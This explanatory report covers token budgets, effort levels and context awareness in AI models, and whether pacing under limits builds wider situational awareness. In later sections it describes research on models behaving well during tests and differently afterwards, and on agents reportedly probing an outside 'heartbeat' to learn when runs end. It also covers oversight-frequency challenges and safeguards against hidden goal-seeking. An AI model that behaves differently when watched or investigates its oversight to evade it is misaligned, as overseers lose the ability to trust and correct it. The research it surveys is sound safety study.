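Compaction replaces a model's history with a short summary, which frees the space that context awareness tracks but should leave the task budget unchanged. Suppose a model has used 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget when its history is compacted. It should still have 83,000 left. If Anthropic's servers do the compaction, they carry that figure over. If the developer's own program does it, the servers have no record of the 45,000 tokens, so the program must send the remaining budget itself. Otherwise the countdown restarts from 128,000, and the model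 paces itself as if it still had the tokens it has already used.

A new user message is supposed to start a fresh budget, but for now the countdown still includes earlier messages that remain in the context. So if a user writes "Continue." after the model has used up its budget, the model may get much less than a full new one.

Task budgets are advisory, and the model may occasionally go over to finish a step that would be worse to abandon halfway. The hard cap is a separate setting that limits the output of each request, and a task can span many requests. With a cap of 16,000 tokens and a budget of 100,000, an agent that ignored its budget could write 15,000 tokens in each of ten requests, or 150,000 in all, without reaching the cap. A developer who needs a firm limit on the whole task has to count requests or tokens in their own program.

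Anthropic advises developers to choose a budget by running typical tasks without one, recording how many tokens each uses, and starting with the 99th percentile. In effect, the developer forecasts R from past runs so that the model does not have to. Because the forecast is for a type of task, it cannot identify the unusual job that will need three times as many tokens.

Anthropic recommends task budgets when a developer wants the model to finish gracefully, summarising its findings and reporting progress as the budget runs down. Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 do something very similar. This behaviour is useful when the remaining work will not fit within a real limit, but harmful when there is room to finish. A test of task budgets therefore needs to record how much budget was left when the model began to wrap up, and whether the work was complete.

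### Effort levels at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google also let developers influence how much a model reasons, mostly by choosing a level rather than a number of tokens. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject "none". At lower levels, the model answers faster and uses fewer tokens. It reasons less on simple tasks at any level.

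For Gemini 2.5 and earlier models, Google Cloud lets developers set a number of tokens, which it calls a "soft upper limit" on the reasoning. If the developer sets nothing, the model decides how many tokens to use, up to 8,192. For Gemini 3 and later, Google Cloud replaced the number with a level, and a request to a Gemini 3 model that contains both returns an error.

Anthropic has made a similar change. According to Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide to setting up agents with different companies' models, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 do not accept a fixed number of reasoning tokens and instead decide how much to reason, guided by an effort level. When Docker's software uses older Claude models through Amazon's cloud service, it still converts the effort level to a fixed number of tokens, 8,192 for "medium" and 16,384 for "high".

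| Setting | What the developer chooses | Does the model see a count? |
|---|---|---|
| Context awareness (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) | Nothing, as it is automatic | Yes, after each tool call |
| Task budget (newer Claude models) | A number of tokens | Yes, a running countdown |
| Reasoning effort (OpenAI) | A level | Unclear |
| Thinking budget (Gemini 2.5 and earlier) | A number of tokens | Unclear |
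| Thinking level (Gemini 3 and later) | A level | Unclear |

OpenAI and Google describe how these settings affect the length and quality of an answer, but not how the setting reaches the model. It could be a word or number in the text the model reads, a limit that software enforces, or both. Google calls its limit "soft", which suggests that software does not simply cut off the reasoning at that number, but Google does not say whether the model can see how many tokens it has used.

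A model needs neither S nor B to follow an effort level. At "low", it might solve the pencil problem in 300 tokens by skipping the double-check, much as L1 wrote fewer self-corrections when it had a small target. The level doesn't set a total, so the same setting could produce 300 tokens on one problem and 30,000 on another. In *MA-Bench*, changing the reasoning effort of Gemini 3.8 Flash did not bring its briefs within a stated word limit, which also suggests that following an effort level and keeping to a limit are separate skills.

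The hard cap remains a separate setting on these models, and it can cause the problem Nie and colleagues measured. Docker warns that older OpenAI reasoning models reason even when developers ask for none, and that the hidden reasoning counts towards the output cap. Its software raises the cap on some short internal jobs, such as writing a title, so that reasoning does not use up all the room for the visible text. There is no setting for a minimum length, and OpenAI tells developers to ask for one in the prompt.

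Developers can give an OpenAI or Google model a running count by writing it into the conversation themselves, as the Budget Tracker did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

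## What a causal model of one's own computation would include

An agent needs a causal model of its budget, as well as a running count, to work out why the count falls, what happens when it reaches zero and what could make it wrong. A causal model here means a representation good enough to predict what an intervention would change.

### Reading a number and setting it

A standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Low air pressure makes the barometer's reading fall and also brings storms, so people can use the reading to predict the weather. Turning the needle by hand does nothing to the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x and leaves all other mechanisms alone. If X is the reading, Y is whether a storm comes and P is probability, then

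P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y)

A low barometer reading is evidence that a storm is coming, but moving the needle to a low reading doesn't make a storm more likely. Someone who knows only that low readings and storms occur together can't predict what moving the needle will do.

The philosopher James Woodward adds that an intervention on a cause must not affect the outcome except through that cause. For example, patients may recover because they expect a pill to help, even if the drug in it does nothing. Putting a token budget in a prompt carries the same risk, since any added sentence might change what a model does.

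Software subtracts the tokens used from the limit to get the number a budget counter displays, and separately compares the two to decide when to stop the run. If a fault made the counter show 5,000 when 50,000 tokens remained, the real limit would stay the same. But an agent that reads the counter may finish early because of the false number, so the fault can still change when the run ends.

### What a model's limits depend on

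A model's substrate is the hardware, serving software and operating rules it runs on. It imposes several limits, each affected by different changes. Verma warns that context length is only an input limit, and separately lists the question of whether a server can hold the contexts of all its current requests.

| Quantity | What it depends on | A change that affects it | A change that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
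| Room in the context window | Window size and everything in the request | Replacing old messages with a summary | A faster machine |
| Tokens left in a task budget | The developer's total and the tokens already used | A larger total | Replacing old messages with a summary |
| Free memory on the server | The length and number of current requests | Long requests from other users | A larger budget that the agent leaves unused |
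| Time to finish | Tokens still to write, machine speed, tool and network delays | A faster machine | A correction to the displayed count |
| Cost | Tokens used and their price | A lower price | A slower machine |

The time a model takes to generate text, for example, depends on the hardware and network, which the prompt doesn't show. Garikaparthi (2026) estimates in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 20 seconds on a home computer's graphics card and 8 seconds through an online service with network delays.

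The causal model should also include people, because they choose many of the limits. In the pencil problem, the company set the cap at 512 tokens. The reasoning model can fit its answer under the cap by reasoning less, but only the company can raise the cap.

### Five tests of rising difficulty

Take an agent that has used 70,000 of its 100,000 tokens. It could show that it understands its budget in five ways:

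1. **Read a displayed count.** Its text states that 30,000 tokens remain, and it uses that figure to choose what to do.
2. **Estimate the count when nothing displays it.** It judges from its own work that roughly 30,000 tokens remain, given the limit.
3. **Predict how its own actions change the count.** Before it opens a file or summarises its history, it can say how many tokens would remain afterwards.
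4. **Say what sets the limit and what would change it.** It can tell a developer's cap from the size of its context window, and predict what raising either would do.
5. **Carry the understanding over to other quantities.** Told that the machine now runs at half speed, it predicts that its writing will take twice as long and use the same number of tokens.

An agent can read or estimate a token count without causal knowledge, just as someone can use a barometer without knowing what moves the needle. Causal knowledge starts to matter when the agent predicts the effect of an action it has not yet taken. This order is only a rough guide, since an agent could learn the causal rules from documentation and still count tokens badly.

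### An agent with 30,000 tokens left

The agent now needs something from a file of 25,000 tokens. Files often take up more of an agent's context than anything else. In one of Anthropic's examples for Claude Code, its coding agent, the user's request takes 45 tokens and the first file the agent reads takes 2,400.

Once it has the information, the agent needs 8,000 more tokens to finish the job. It has three options:

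- Read the file itself, for 25,000 tokens.
- Write a 3,000-token summary to replace its history, and then read the file.
- Hand the reading to a second model, for 500 tokens of instructions and a 2,000-token reply.

The right choice depends on what the limit of 100,000 covers. If it is the size of the context window, a summary frees space. For example, if the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions take up 10,000 of the 70,000 tokens in the window, the summary could replace the other 60,000. The limit could instead be a budget for the whole task, like Anthropic's task budgets, in which case summarizing doesn't restore any of it. The operator could also make the two models share one budget.

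This table shows how many tokens the agent would have left at the end. A negative number is a shortfall.

| Option | Limit on the context window | Limit on the whole task | Whole-task limit shared with the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | −3,000 | −3,000 | −3,000 |
| Summarise, then read | 54,000 | −6,000 | −6,000 |
| Hand over the reading | 19,500 | 19,500 | −5,500 |

An agent following a simple rule, such as "when few tokens remain, do whatever uses the fewest tokens now", would delegate the reading. An agent with a causal model could make the same choice under the window limit and would have to make it under the whole-task limit, so an observer would see no difference between the two agents.

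The simple rule and the causal model lead to different choices when the operator makes the models share a budget. An agent following the simple rule still hands over the reading, and it runs out of budget 5,500 tokens short. An agent with a causal model would predict that none of the three options fits. It might search the file for the few lines it needs, or tell the user that the job needs a larger budget.

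### Making the counter wrong

A false counter separates the two agents more directly, because the researcher changes the displayed number but not the actual limit. The test must include some clue that the counter is wrong, since without one even an agent with a perfect causal model should trust it.

Here is how the design might work with a limit on the whole task, assuming that reading the file directly gives a better result than a second model's short report:

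| What happens | Displayed | Really left | Simple rule | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 30,000 | 30,000 | Hand over | Hand over |
| The counter is wrong and nothing reveals it | 30,000 | 130,000 | Hand over | Hand over |
| A log states that the operator raised the limit by 100,000 and the counter still uses the old one | 30,000 | 130,000 | Hand over | Read the file |
| The agent summarises its history and the counter restarts | 100,000 | 27,000 | Read the file | Hand over |

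The restarting counter can happen in practice, as with Anthropic's task budgets when a developer's own program does the summarising.

An agent could also pass the test by following the most recent message about budgets. To detect this, a researcher could add a condition in which the log reports a change to a different agent's limit. An agent with a causal model of its own computation would ignore that change.

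No published experiment seems to use this full design. The closest is *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which varied the stated limit and the enforced limit separately. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, tried to repair each of 136 short programs four times under each condition.

| Budget stated in the prompt | Limit the software enforced | Programs repaired |
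|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 73.5% |
| 1,532 | 40,000 | 76.5% |
| None | 1,532 | 53.5% |
| None, but an unrelated sentence | 1,532 | 60.7% |
| 1,532 | 1,532 | 57.9% |

When the prompt stated an unenforced budget of 1,532 tokens, 22% of runs still reached the hidden ceiling of 40,000, compared with 25% when it stated no budget. The model seems to have mostly disregarded the number. It may not have used the number at all, or it may have detected that exceeding it had no consequence. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the model received no information about whether the limit was real.

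When the limit was enforced, stating the budget raised the success rate by 4.4 points compared with not mentioning it, but the unrelated sentence, which described the task as one of a batch of evaluations, raised it by 7.2. Woodward's condition guards against this problem. The Budget Tracker experiments did not include an unrelated sentence as a control, so some of the tracker's gains may come from adding text of any kind. Added text alone probably doesn't explain all of the tracker's largest gain on coding tasks, which was 18.6 points.

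Nabi and colleagues also found that a countdown at every turn did no better than a neutral line (58.0% versus 58.7%). But the enforced limit allowed only about two attempts, each of which had to be a complete program, so the agent had too few choices to make much use of the countdown, however well it understood it.

### What good pacing would prove

Two theorems suggest that a reasoning model that paced itself well under any change to its budget rules would have to contain something like a causal model. But both theorems rest on assumptions that an agent with a token budget violates.

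Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, represent an environment as a diagram of which variables directly affect which, with the probability of each value given its causes. They define an agent's regret as the gap between its average score and the best possible one. They prove that if an agent chooses perfectly after every simple intervention on the environment and every random mixture of such interventions, an observer can reconstruct the diagram for everything that affects the score from the agent's choices alone. If the agent has a small regret, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret, and may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well.

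The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. In the file example, say the limit covers the context window with probability p and the whole task otherwise, and the agent knows p. Summarising then works 90% of the time under a window limit and never under a whole-task limit, while handing over works 60% of the time under both. Summarising is better when

0.9 × p > 0.6

so a perfect agent switches at p = 2/3. An observer who knows the 60% figure and sees the switch at 2/3 can calculate the 90%. If the agent switched at 3/4 instead, its choices would imply 80%.

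The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, as when a doctor reads a scan. Pacing violates this assumption, because every token an agent writes leaves fewer for later. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but did not prove it. The theorem also requires the agent to choose well after interventions on every variable in the environment, including hidden ones, which is far more than anyone could test on a deployed model.

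Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents whose actions do change the environment. Their agent pursues goals made of up to n steps in sequence, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the value an observer recovers from the agent's choices, then

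|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps, so an agent that succeeds at longer goals must have a more accurate model. They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no model. An agent that always does whatever uses the fewest tokens now is close to this case.

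Here the agent has to see the full state of its environment, the environment's rules must stay fixed, and every state must be reachable from every other. All three conditions can fail, because a cap may be hidden from the agent, a company can update its software, and a run that has ended can't return to an earlier state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes some of these conditions by allowing hidden information, random choices and good performance only on average. An agent that can't see everything need not accurately model the hidden machinery, but its memory must separate histories that lead to clearly different outcomes on the tasks that test it. For instance, an agent with no counter would need a different internal state after 20,000 tokens than after 90,000 if the number of tokens used determines which action will work.

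An agent that pursued many goals in one fixed environment would still not learn that the limit determines what the counter shows. Richens and colleagues point out that if two variables always change together, the environment's transition probabilities usually don't reveal which one causes the other. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does. With a working counter, an agent could complete thousands of different tasks without needing to know whether changing the counter would change the limit, but that knowledge would matter if the counter broke.

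For the same reason, good pacing shows knowledge only of what the researchers varied. Suppose they change the size of the limit and whether tool results count towards it, and a model paces itself well every time. Its choices must then contain information about both, but need not contain any about server memory or who sets the limit, because the best choice never depended on those. More generally, Nayebi notes that no theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test. The theorems also don't show that the agent plans with the information or could put it into words.

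### How far the published evidence reaches

The Budget Tracker experiments suggest that some models can read a displayed count and act on it, although Nabi and colleagues found that a count doesn't always help. Estimating a hidden count is harder. When Igbinedion and colleagues asked reasoning models to estimate the length of their own long outputs, the models were off by roughly a fifth on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how much room it had left.

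The evidence that agents can predict the effect of their own actions is weak. Lin and colleagues found that forecasts of the tokens a task still needed were usually too low, and those forecasts covered the whole task, not single actions. In *TokenCast*, a software controller adds the tokens already used to a forecast of those to come and stops the run if the sum exceeds the budget. There seem to be no published experiments in which an agent predicts how many tokens it would have left after reading a particular file or summarising its history, and each prediction is checked.

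No controlled experiment has tested whether a model can explain what sets its limit and predict what would change it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mentions a public investigation of agents that investigators believe came from internal OpenAI runs. The agents reportedly used an outside "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end. This suggests that some agents investigate the end of a run, but an agent could learn when its run ends without knowing who or what ends it.

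The best evidence on whether understanding carries over to other quantities concerns time. Garikaparthi found that older models mostly judged how long a task would take by how hard it looked. On 11 pairs of tasks where the harder-looking one finished sooner, GPT-5 picked the slower task only twice.

Newer agents do better when they have access to a clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on 222 tasks for a set time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long.

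Most of this skill seems to depend on clues in the text. The researchers also asked the agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see its full session, and by 5.4 without timestamps and other time cues. Astra and Fable were off by a factor of about 2.6 without the cues. Much of the error came from short exam questions. On the other tasks, Astra was typically off by a factor of 1.4, Sol by 1.7 and Fable by 2.0, so the agents could still roughly estimate the time from the work itself.

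In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a question. It reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock, wrote that it was checking to keep to the requested time, and answered after 15 minutes. It could read a clock, but it counted time only from its first reading and left out the ten minutes of reasoning before it.

The agents' time forecasts were also mostly too high, whereas the models in Lin and colleagues' tests forecast too few tokens. A model that calculated time from tokens, using the right speed and tool delays, should be wrong in the same direction on both. This is only weak evidence that models estimate the two separately, because the tests used different models and questions.

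A direct test would be easy to run, because some companies already offer the same model at different speeds. A researcher could tell an agent which speed it is running at and ask it to forecast both time and tokens for the same task. If the agent had a causal model, a faster setting would shorten its time forecast but not change its token forecast. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave for future work the question of whether an agent estimates time better when it knows its generation speed. There seem to be no comparable experiments on server memory.

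## Whether budget awareness leads to wider self-knowledge

An agent could pass all five tests of how well it understands its budget and still know little else about itself, such as who trained it or whether it is currently being tested. Situational awareness means knowing such things and using that knowledge. Learning to pace itself might teach a model more about itself in general, the skill might stay separate from other self-knowledge, or the outcome might depend mainly on what developers show the model. Researchers have defended the general ideas behind each of these views, mostly without discussing token budgets.

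### Situational awareness by degrees

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, set three conditions for situational awareness. A model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, be able to recognise which of those stages it is in, and know that all this applies to itself, which they call self-locating knowledge. Their example is Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

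A model may have read that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a context window of 200,000 tokens, but it can apply that fact to itself only if it knows that it is Claude Sonnet 4.5. A line such as "Token usage: 35000/200000" describes the current run, so the model can use it without knowing its own name, how its developers trained it or whether anyone is testing it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) places situational awareness on a spectrum from basic to advanced. At the advanced end, a model can use knowledge of how its supervisors will react to its behaviour, what interface it acts through, and the fact that it is a machine-learning system on physical hardware. An accurate token count would sit near the basic end, but that doesn't make it a step towards more advanced self-knowledge.

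A model might also gain wider self-knowledge without practice with budgets. Berglund and colleagues expect larger models to form ever more detailed representations of the world from their training text, including earlier language models, the companies that made them and the hardware they run on. They think it plausible that such a representation would eventually include which model it belongs to. If so, a model could learn most of what there is to know about token limits from its training text, and practice with budgets would matter only if it taught the model something more.

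### How pacing could teach a model about itself

Practice could also reward accurate beliefs. An accurate belief about a limit helps a model pace itself, so training that rewards good pacing also rewards the belief. The same should hold for beliefs about what sets the limit, provided they affect which choice is best.

Take the earlier agent, for which summarising works 90% of the time under a window limit and never under a whole-task limit, while handing a file to a second model works 60% of the time under both. Let p be the share of training tasks with a window limit. An agent that can't tell the limits apart has to use one option throughout, so its best success rate is the larger of 0.9p and 0.6. An agent that can tell them apart succeeds at a rate of

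0.9p + 0.6(1 − p)

| Share of tasks with a window limit | Can't tell the limits apart | Can tell them apart | Gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| 67% | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| 90% | 81% | 87% | 6 points |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

The gain disappears when every training task has the same kind of limit. The published training methods varied the size of the budget and little else. L1's targets, for example, varied widely but always meant the same thing. By this argument, such training gives a model a reason to track a number but no reason to learn where the number comes from. Developers who train agents under many different harnesses may be unintentionally giving them a reason to learn where their limits come from.

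Ngo and colleagues make a similar argument about self-knowledge in general. They expect reinforcement learning to reward a model for knowing what it knows, because this makes its stated confidence more accurate, and for understanding its own abilities, because this helps it choose an approach that will succeed. Judging whether a task will fit in the remaining tokens requires the second kind of self-knowledge, since the answer depends on how many tokens the model usually needs for such problems.

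Berglund and colleagues describe a case in which a model would benefit from both counting tokens and knowing about its own training. Suppose developers removed every document from a training set that matched an earlier one for 2,000 tokens. If a remaining document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, the next token must be different. A model could predict this if it had read about the rule, knew that the rule applied to its own training data and kept count of the tokens. They call the discussion speculative and note that a model might learn such patterns from examples before it used the rule.

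In one of their experiments, a model used facts from its training text to earn more reward during reinforcement learning. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small model, on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. The descriptions included no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on English requests for a film review by Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 more for being in German. After 500 steps, the model answered in German 88% of the time, and its average reward reached 9.16. A second model, trained without the descriptions of Pangolin, never found the bonus, and its average reward levelled off at about 0.95.

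A model that had read how a harness counts tokens might likewise find a good pacing strategy sooner. But a second result of the experiment weakens the case. After the reinforcement learning, the model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named a different chatbot. The fact about Pangolin had led it to a habit that no longer depended on that fact. Similarly, a model that starts pacing itself because of a belief about its limits could end up with a habit of giving short answers.

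Another argument is that a model that divides its tokens between exploring, checking and answering is already planning how to use a resource, and could apply the same planning to time, money or server memory. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) gives a general version as a theorem. If a model has some facts about itself to reason from, improving its reasoning also improves its reasoning about itself. Leading models have such facts, since they can state that they are AI systems and name their developers. But the proof covers only "general purpose" improvements, and a truly general improvement will help with reasoning about any subject, including the model itself. The theorem leaves open whether practice with token budgets produces a general improvement or a skill that works only on budgets.

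### Why the skill could stay narrow

A model can use a displayed number without knowing where it comes from. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* hypothesises that a tracker showing an agent its budget would let the agent "internalize resource constraints" without extra training, and the agents tested did use tool calls better with the tracker. However, an agent that simply followed the tracker's spending instructions would behave the same way as one that understood the constraint.

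A model's length estimates may describe the text rather than the model's internal state. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) proposes criteria for when a model's report concerns its own internal state: an observer with full access to the model's computations must be able to check the report, the state must not be directly visible in the text, and the report must change when the state changes, even if the text stays the same.

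The number of tokens a model has written fails the second criterion, because anyone with the text and the tokenizer can count them. The number still to come is less clear-cut, because it depends on what this particular model would write next. But a forecast can also rest on patterns common to many models, such as long questions getting long answers, and probes for remaining length often failed when researchers applied them to a new kind of task.

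One way to separate the two is to test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a different model can. Geiping cites mixed results. Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models could do this, while Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models about their own knowledge of language. Neither finding concerns answer lengths.

Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between completing tasks and forecasting their token use, which also suggests that forecasting is a separate skill. If general ability does little to improve budget awareness, budget awareness may do little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. This inference is loose, though, because two kinds of self-knowledge could depend on each other even if neither depended much on general ability.

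### What developers can design in or out

Both of those arguments treat self-knowledge as something that training may or may not produce, but developers also choose what information a model gets and whether anything carries over from one step to the next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using those choices to build a capable system with "no built-in situational awareness". This system, called the Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals.

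The design has two parts. A world model proposes causal theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaging over the theories. Such a system could know many facts about token limits, servers and AI companies, but it would lack the self-locating knowledge that some of these facts apply to itself.

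Bengio and colleagues base this on an account of agency with three parts, each a matter of degree: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and the pursuit of goals. To pursue a goal, a system has to keep it in lasting memory, which may also hold beliefs about its surroundings and itself. They think this combination often leads to situational awareness. The Scientist AI would therefore have no lasting memory. Every question would go to a fresh copy, and the same question would always get the same answer. A budget counter does not fit naturally into this design, because a running total is useful only to a system whose next step depends on its earlier ones.

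A user could easily turn the Scientist AI into an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that a program could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next, carry out the answer and put the results into the next question. The harness around an ordinary agent does much the same, and the text it adds can include a line saying that 30,000 tokens remain. Bengio and colleagues also worry that a hidden goal-seeking process could work out its situation from clues in the question. As safeguards, they propose leaving the AI itself out of the question or, where that is impossible, asking the system to suppose that its answers have no effect on the world.

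Even a system without goals has to cope with limited computation. The inference machine's quick answers would be approximate, so Bengio and colleagues would let it spend a variable amount of time on explanations and arguments before giving a probability, much as reasoning models do. They would favour short explanations that reduce uncertainty the most, and would estimate how much error comes from limited computation, which they call computational uncertainty. Suppose an operator blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing harm. If the system estimates 0.8%, but limited computation means the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%, the operator should block the action.

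Such a system would have something close to budget awareness, since it could estimate how much a lack of computation had affected an answer. It would have no goals, no memory of earlier questions and no need to know what it was. The design suggests that a system could have budget awareness without wider self-knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues presented it as a research plan and have yet to demonstrate it at the scale of leading models.

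They also give an argument against the idea that limits encourage self-knowledge. A system with too little computation is under constant pressure to use it for accurate predictions, so planning towards a hidden goal would make its predictions worse. Something similar could hold for tokens. A model that uses tokens to work out who set its limit has fewer left for the task, so doing this is worthwhile only if the answer changes what the model should do.

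### What hiding the limit costs

Developers of ordinary reasoning models could use part of this approach by enforcing limits in software without telling the model. The obvious drawback is that the model can be cut off without warning, which spoiled most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers in Wondering About AI's informal test.

For a single answer, budget forcing can avoid most of that loss without telling the model anything, if the software ends the reasoning early enough to leave room for the answer.

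Agents are harder to stop from outside because their actions have effects. Suppose an agent finds a cheaper supplier, orders the pencils there and is about to cancel the first order when the software ends its run, leaving the school with two orders. A developer who hides the limit has to make sure the software stops the agent only at safe points, or that another program can undo a half-finished job. It is uncertain how much a developer loses in practice by hiding the limit, since the Budget Tracker helped coding agents a great deal near their limit, while Nabi and colleagues gained little by stating an enforced limit.

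Developers can also show the number and leave out the circumstances. Compare these two lines:

- "30,000 tokens remain."
- "This evaluation run has a cap of 100,000 tokens, and 30,000 remain."

Both lines give the agent the same figure for pacing. The second also tells it that someone is testing it, which is part of what Berglund and colleagues mean by situational awareness. This part especially worries them because a model with harmful aims could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. However, the first line doesn't tell the agent whether summarising its history would free any tokens. In the earlier example, knowing the kind of limit improved results by up to 20 points. A developer could say which kind applies in one more sentence, without mentioning who set the limit or why.

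A model can learn of a limit that is hidden from it. An earlier answer that stops mid-sentence is evidence of a cap, and training text describes common caps. The "heartbeat" case that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention also suggests that some agents look for information they haven't been given.

### Whether self-knowledge spreads

The first two views make different predictions about what happens when a model learns one fact about itself. If self-knowledge spreads, the model's knowledge of other facts about itself should also improve. Geiping's experiment is the closest test, although it did not involve token counts.

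Some language models split each layer into many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The text doesn't show which experts the model used. Geiping trained several such models to answer questions about this, such as which expert a certain layer ranked highest for the word "cat". Other questions were about the probabilities the model had given to possible next tokens and what its middle layers would have predicted.

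The training had to keep the models from learning to guess from the text. Geiping took each correct answer from the same computation the model was being trained on, because the true answers change as the model trains. Geiping also gave examples that a simple lookup table could have answered from the word alone only a tenth as much weight as the others.

The models learned to answer most kinds of question, including questions phrased in new ways and questions about tokens further back in the conversation. When training had changed the true answer, they mostly gave the new one. However, they couldn't learn to report what share of the work went to the leading expert. When two experts were nearly tied and rounding differences decided between them, a model would name one of the two but could only guess which.

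Geiping then used the Situational Awareness Dataset to check whether the main model, which has 8 billion parameters, had gained wider self-knowledge. Its overall score fell from 42.4 before the training to between 39.4 and 41.5 afterwards, depending on the version. However, the version trained on expert questions made fewer claims that only a human could make, did slightly better on questions about its own responses to hypothetical sentences, and may have become a little more aware of being tested.

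This result counts against the idea that self-knowledge spreads by itself. As Geiping recounts, Perez and Long suggested in 2023 that training a model on checkable questions about itself could make its other self-reports more reliable, but here the overall score did not rise. The result counts less against the argument from pacing, because the training rewarded the model for reporting its internal states and gave it no reason to use them. With a budget, a model does better on its tasks when it acts on what it knows. An equivalent experiment would train a model to pace itself under varied rules and then test it on the same dataset.

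### Whether the kinds of self-knowledge rise together

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), it has seven task categories and more than 13,000 questions. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes tasks in the dataset that require models to report facts about themselves, recognise their own text, work out where they are deployed, and follow instructions that depend on knowing what they are. Because the dataset covers so many abilities, a single score can hide a gain in one and a loss in another, as the changes Geiping saw illustrate.

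It is also unclear how much a high score reflects self-knowledge. A model can answer "Who made you?" by recalling a sentence from its training, as it would any other fact. Ngo and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of an older set of questions about models' design and training. This shows that the information was available to the model, but it is little evidence of whether the model used it.

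Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) review 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They consider it unclear what the dataset measures, because its scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. They rate the claim that models have situational awareness "weakly implausible", a judgement of the evidence rather than a probability. The study with the best methods found evidence against the claim, and two others found evidence for it but did not rule out memorisation.

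That rating depends heavily on how strictly one judges the studies. Strict scoring would change it to "highly implausible", and generous scoring to "weakly plausible". It also covers only models up to mid-2025, and later results look different.

Google tests its models on eleven situational awareness challenges that Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2025. That November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported a score of 3 out of 11. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported a success rate of almost 100% on three challenges that no other model had solved consistently: "max tokens", "context size mod" and "oversight frequency". The new model's results on the other challenges were inconsistent, and it stayed below Google's alert threshold.

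Going by their names, two of the three challenges concern token limits and the third concerns how often someone checks the model's work. All three became solvable in the same model, which fits the idea that knowledge of limits and knowledge of supervision develop together. A simpler explanation is that all three need the same practical skill, such as finding the setting that controls something. The uneven results on the other challenges favour this explanation, since a broad rise in self-knowledge should have helped with those too.

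The results show fast progress on tasks that require a model to trace a limit to its source. *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, December 2024) tested whether agents could work out that their own configuration was limiting them. Only the most capable models managed any of this, and none passed the hardest versions. If Google's two token challenges are of this kind, a leading model could do it almost every time fourteen months later. That would be evidence that the model can identify what sets its limit, which an accurate count alone cannot provide, but it would not show whether the model learned this from practice with budgets or from becoming better at investigating software.
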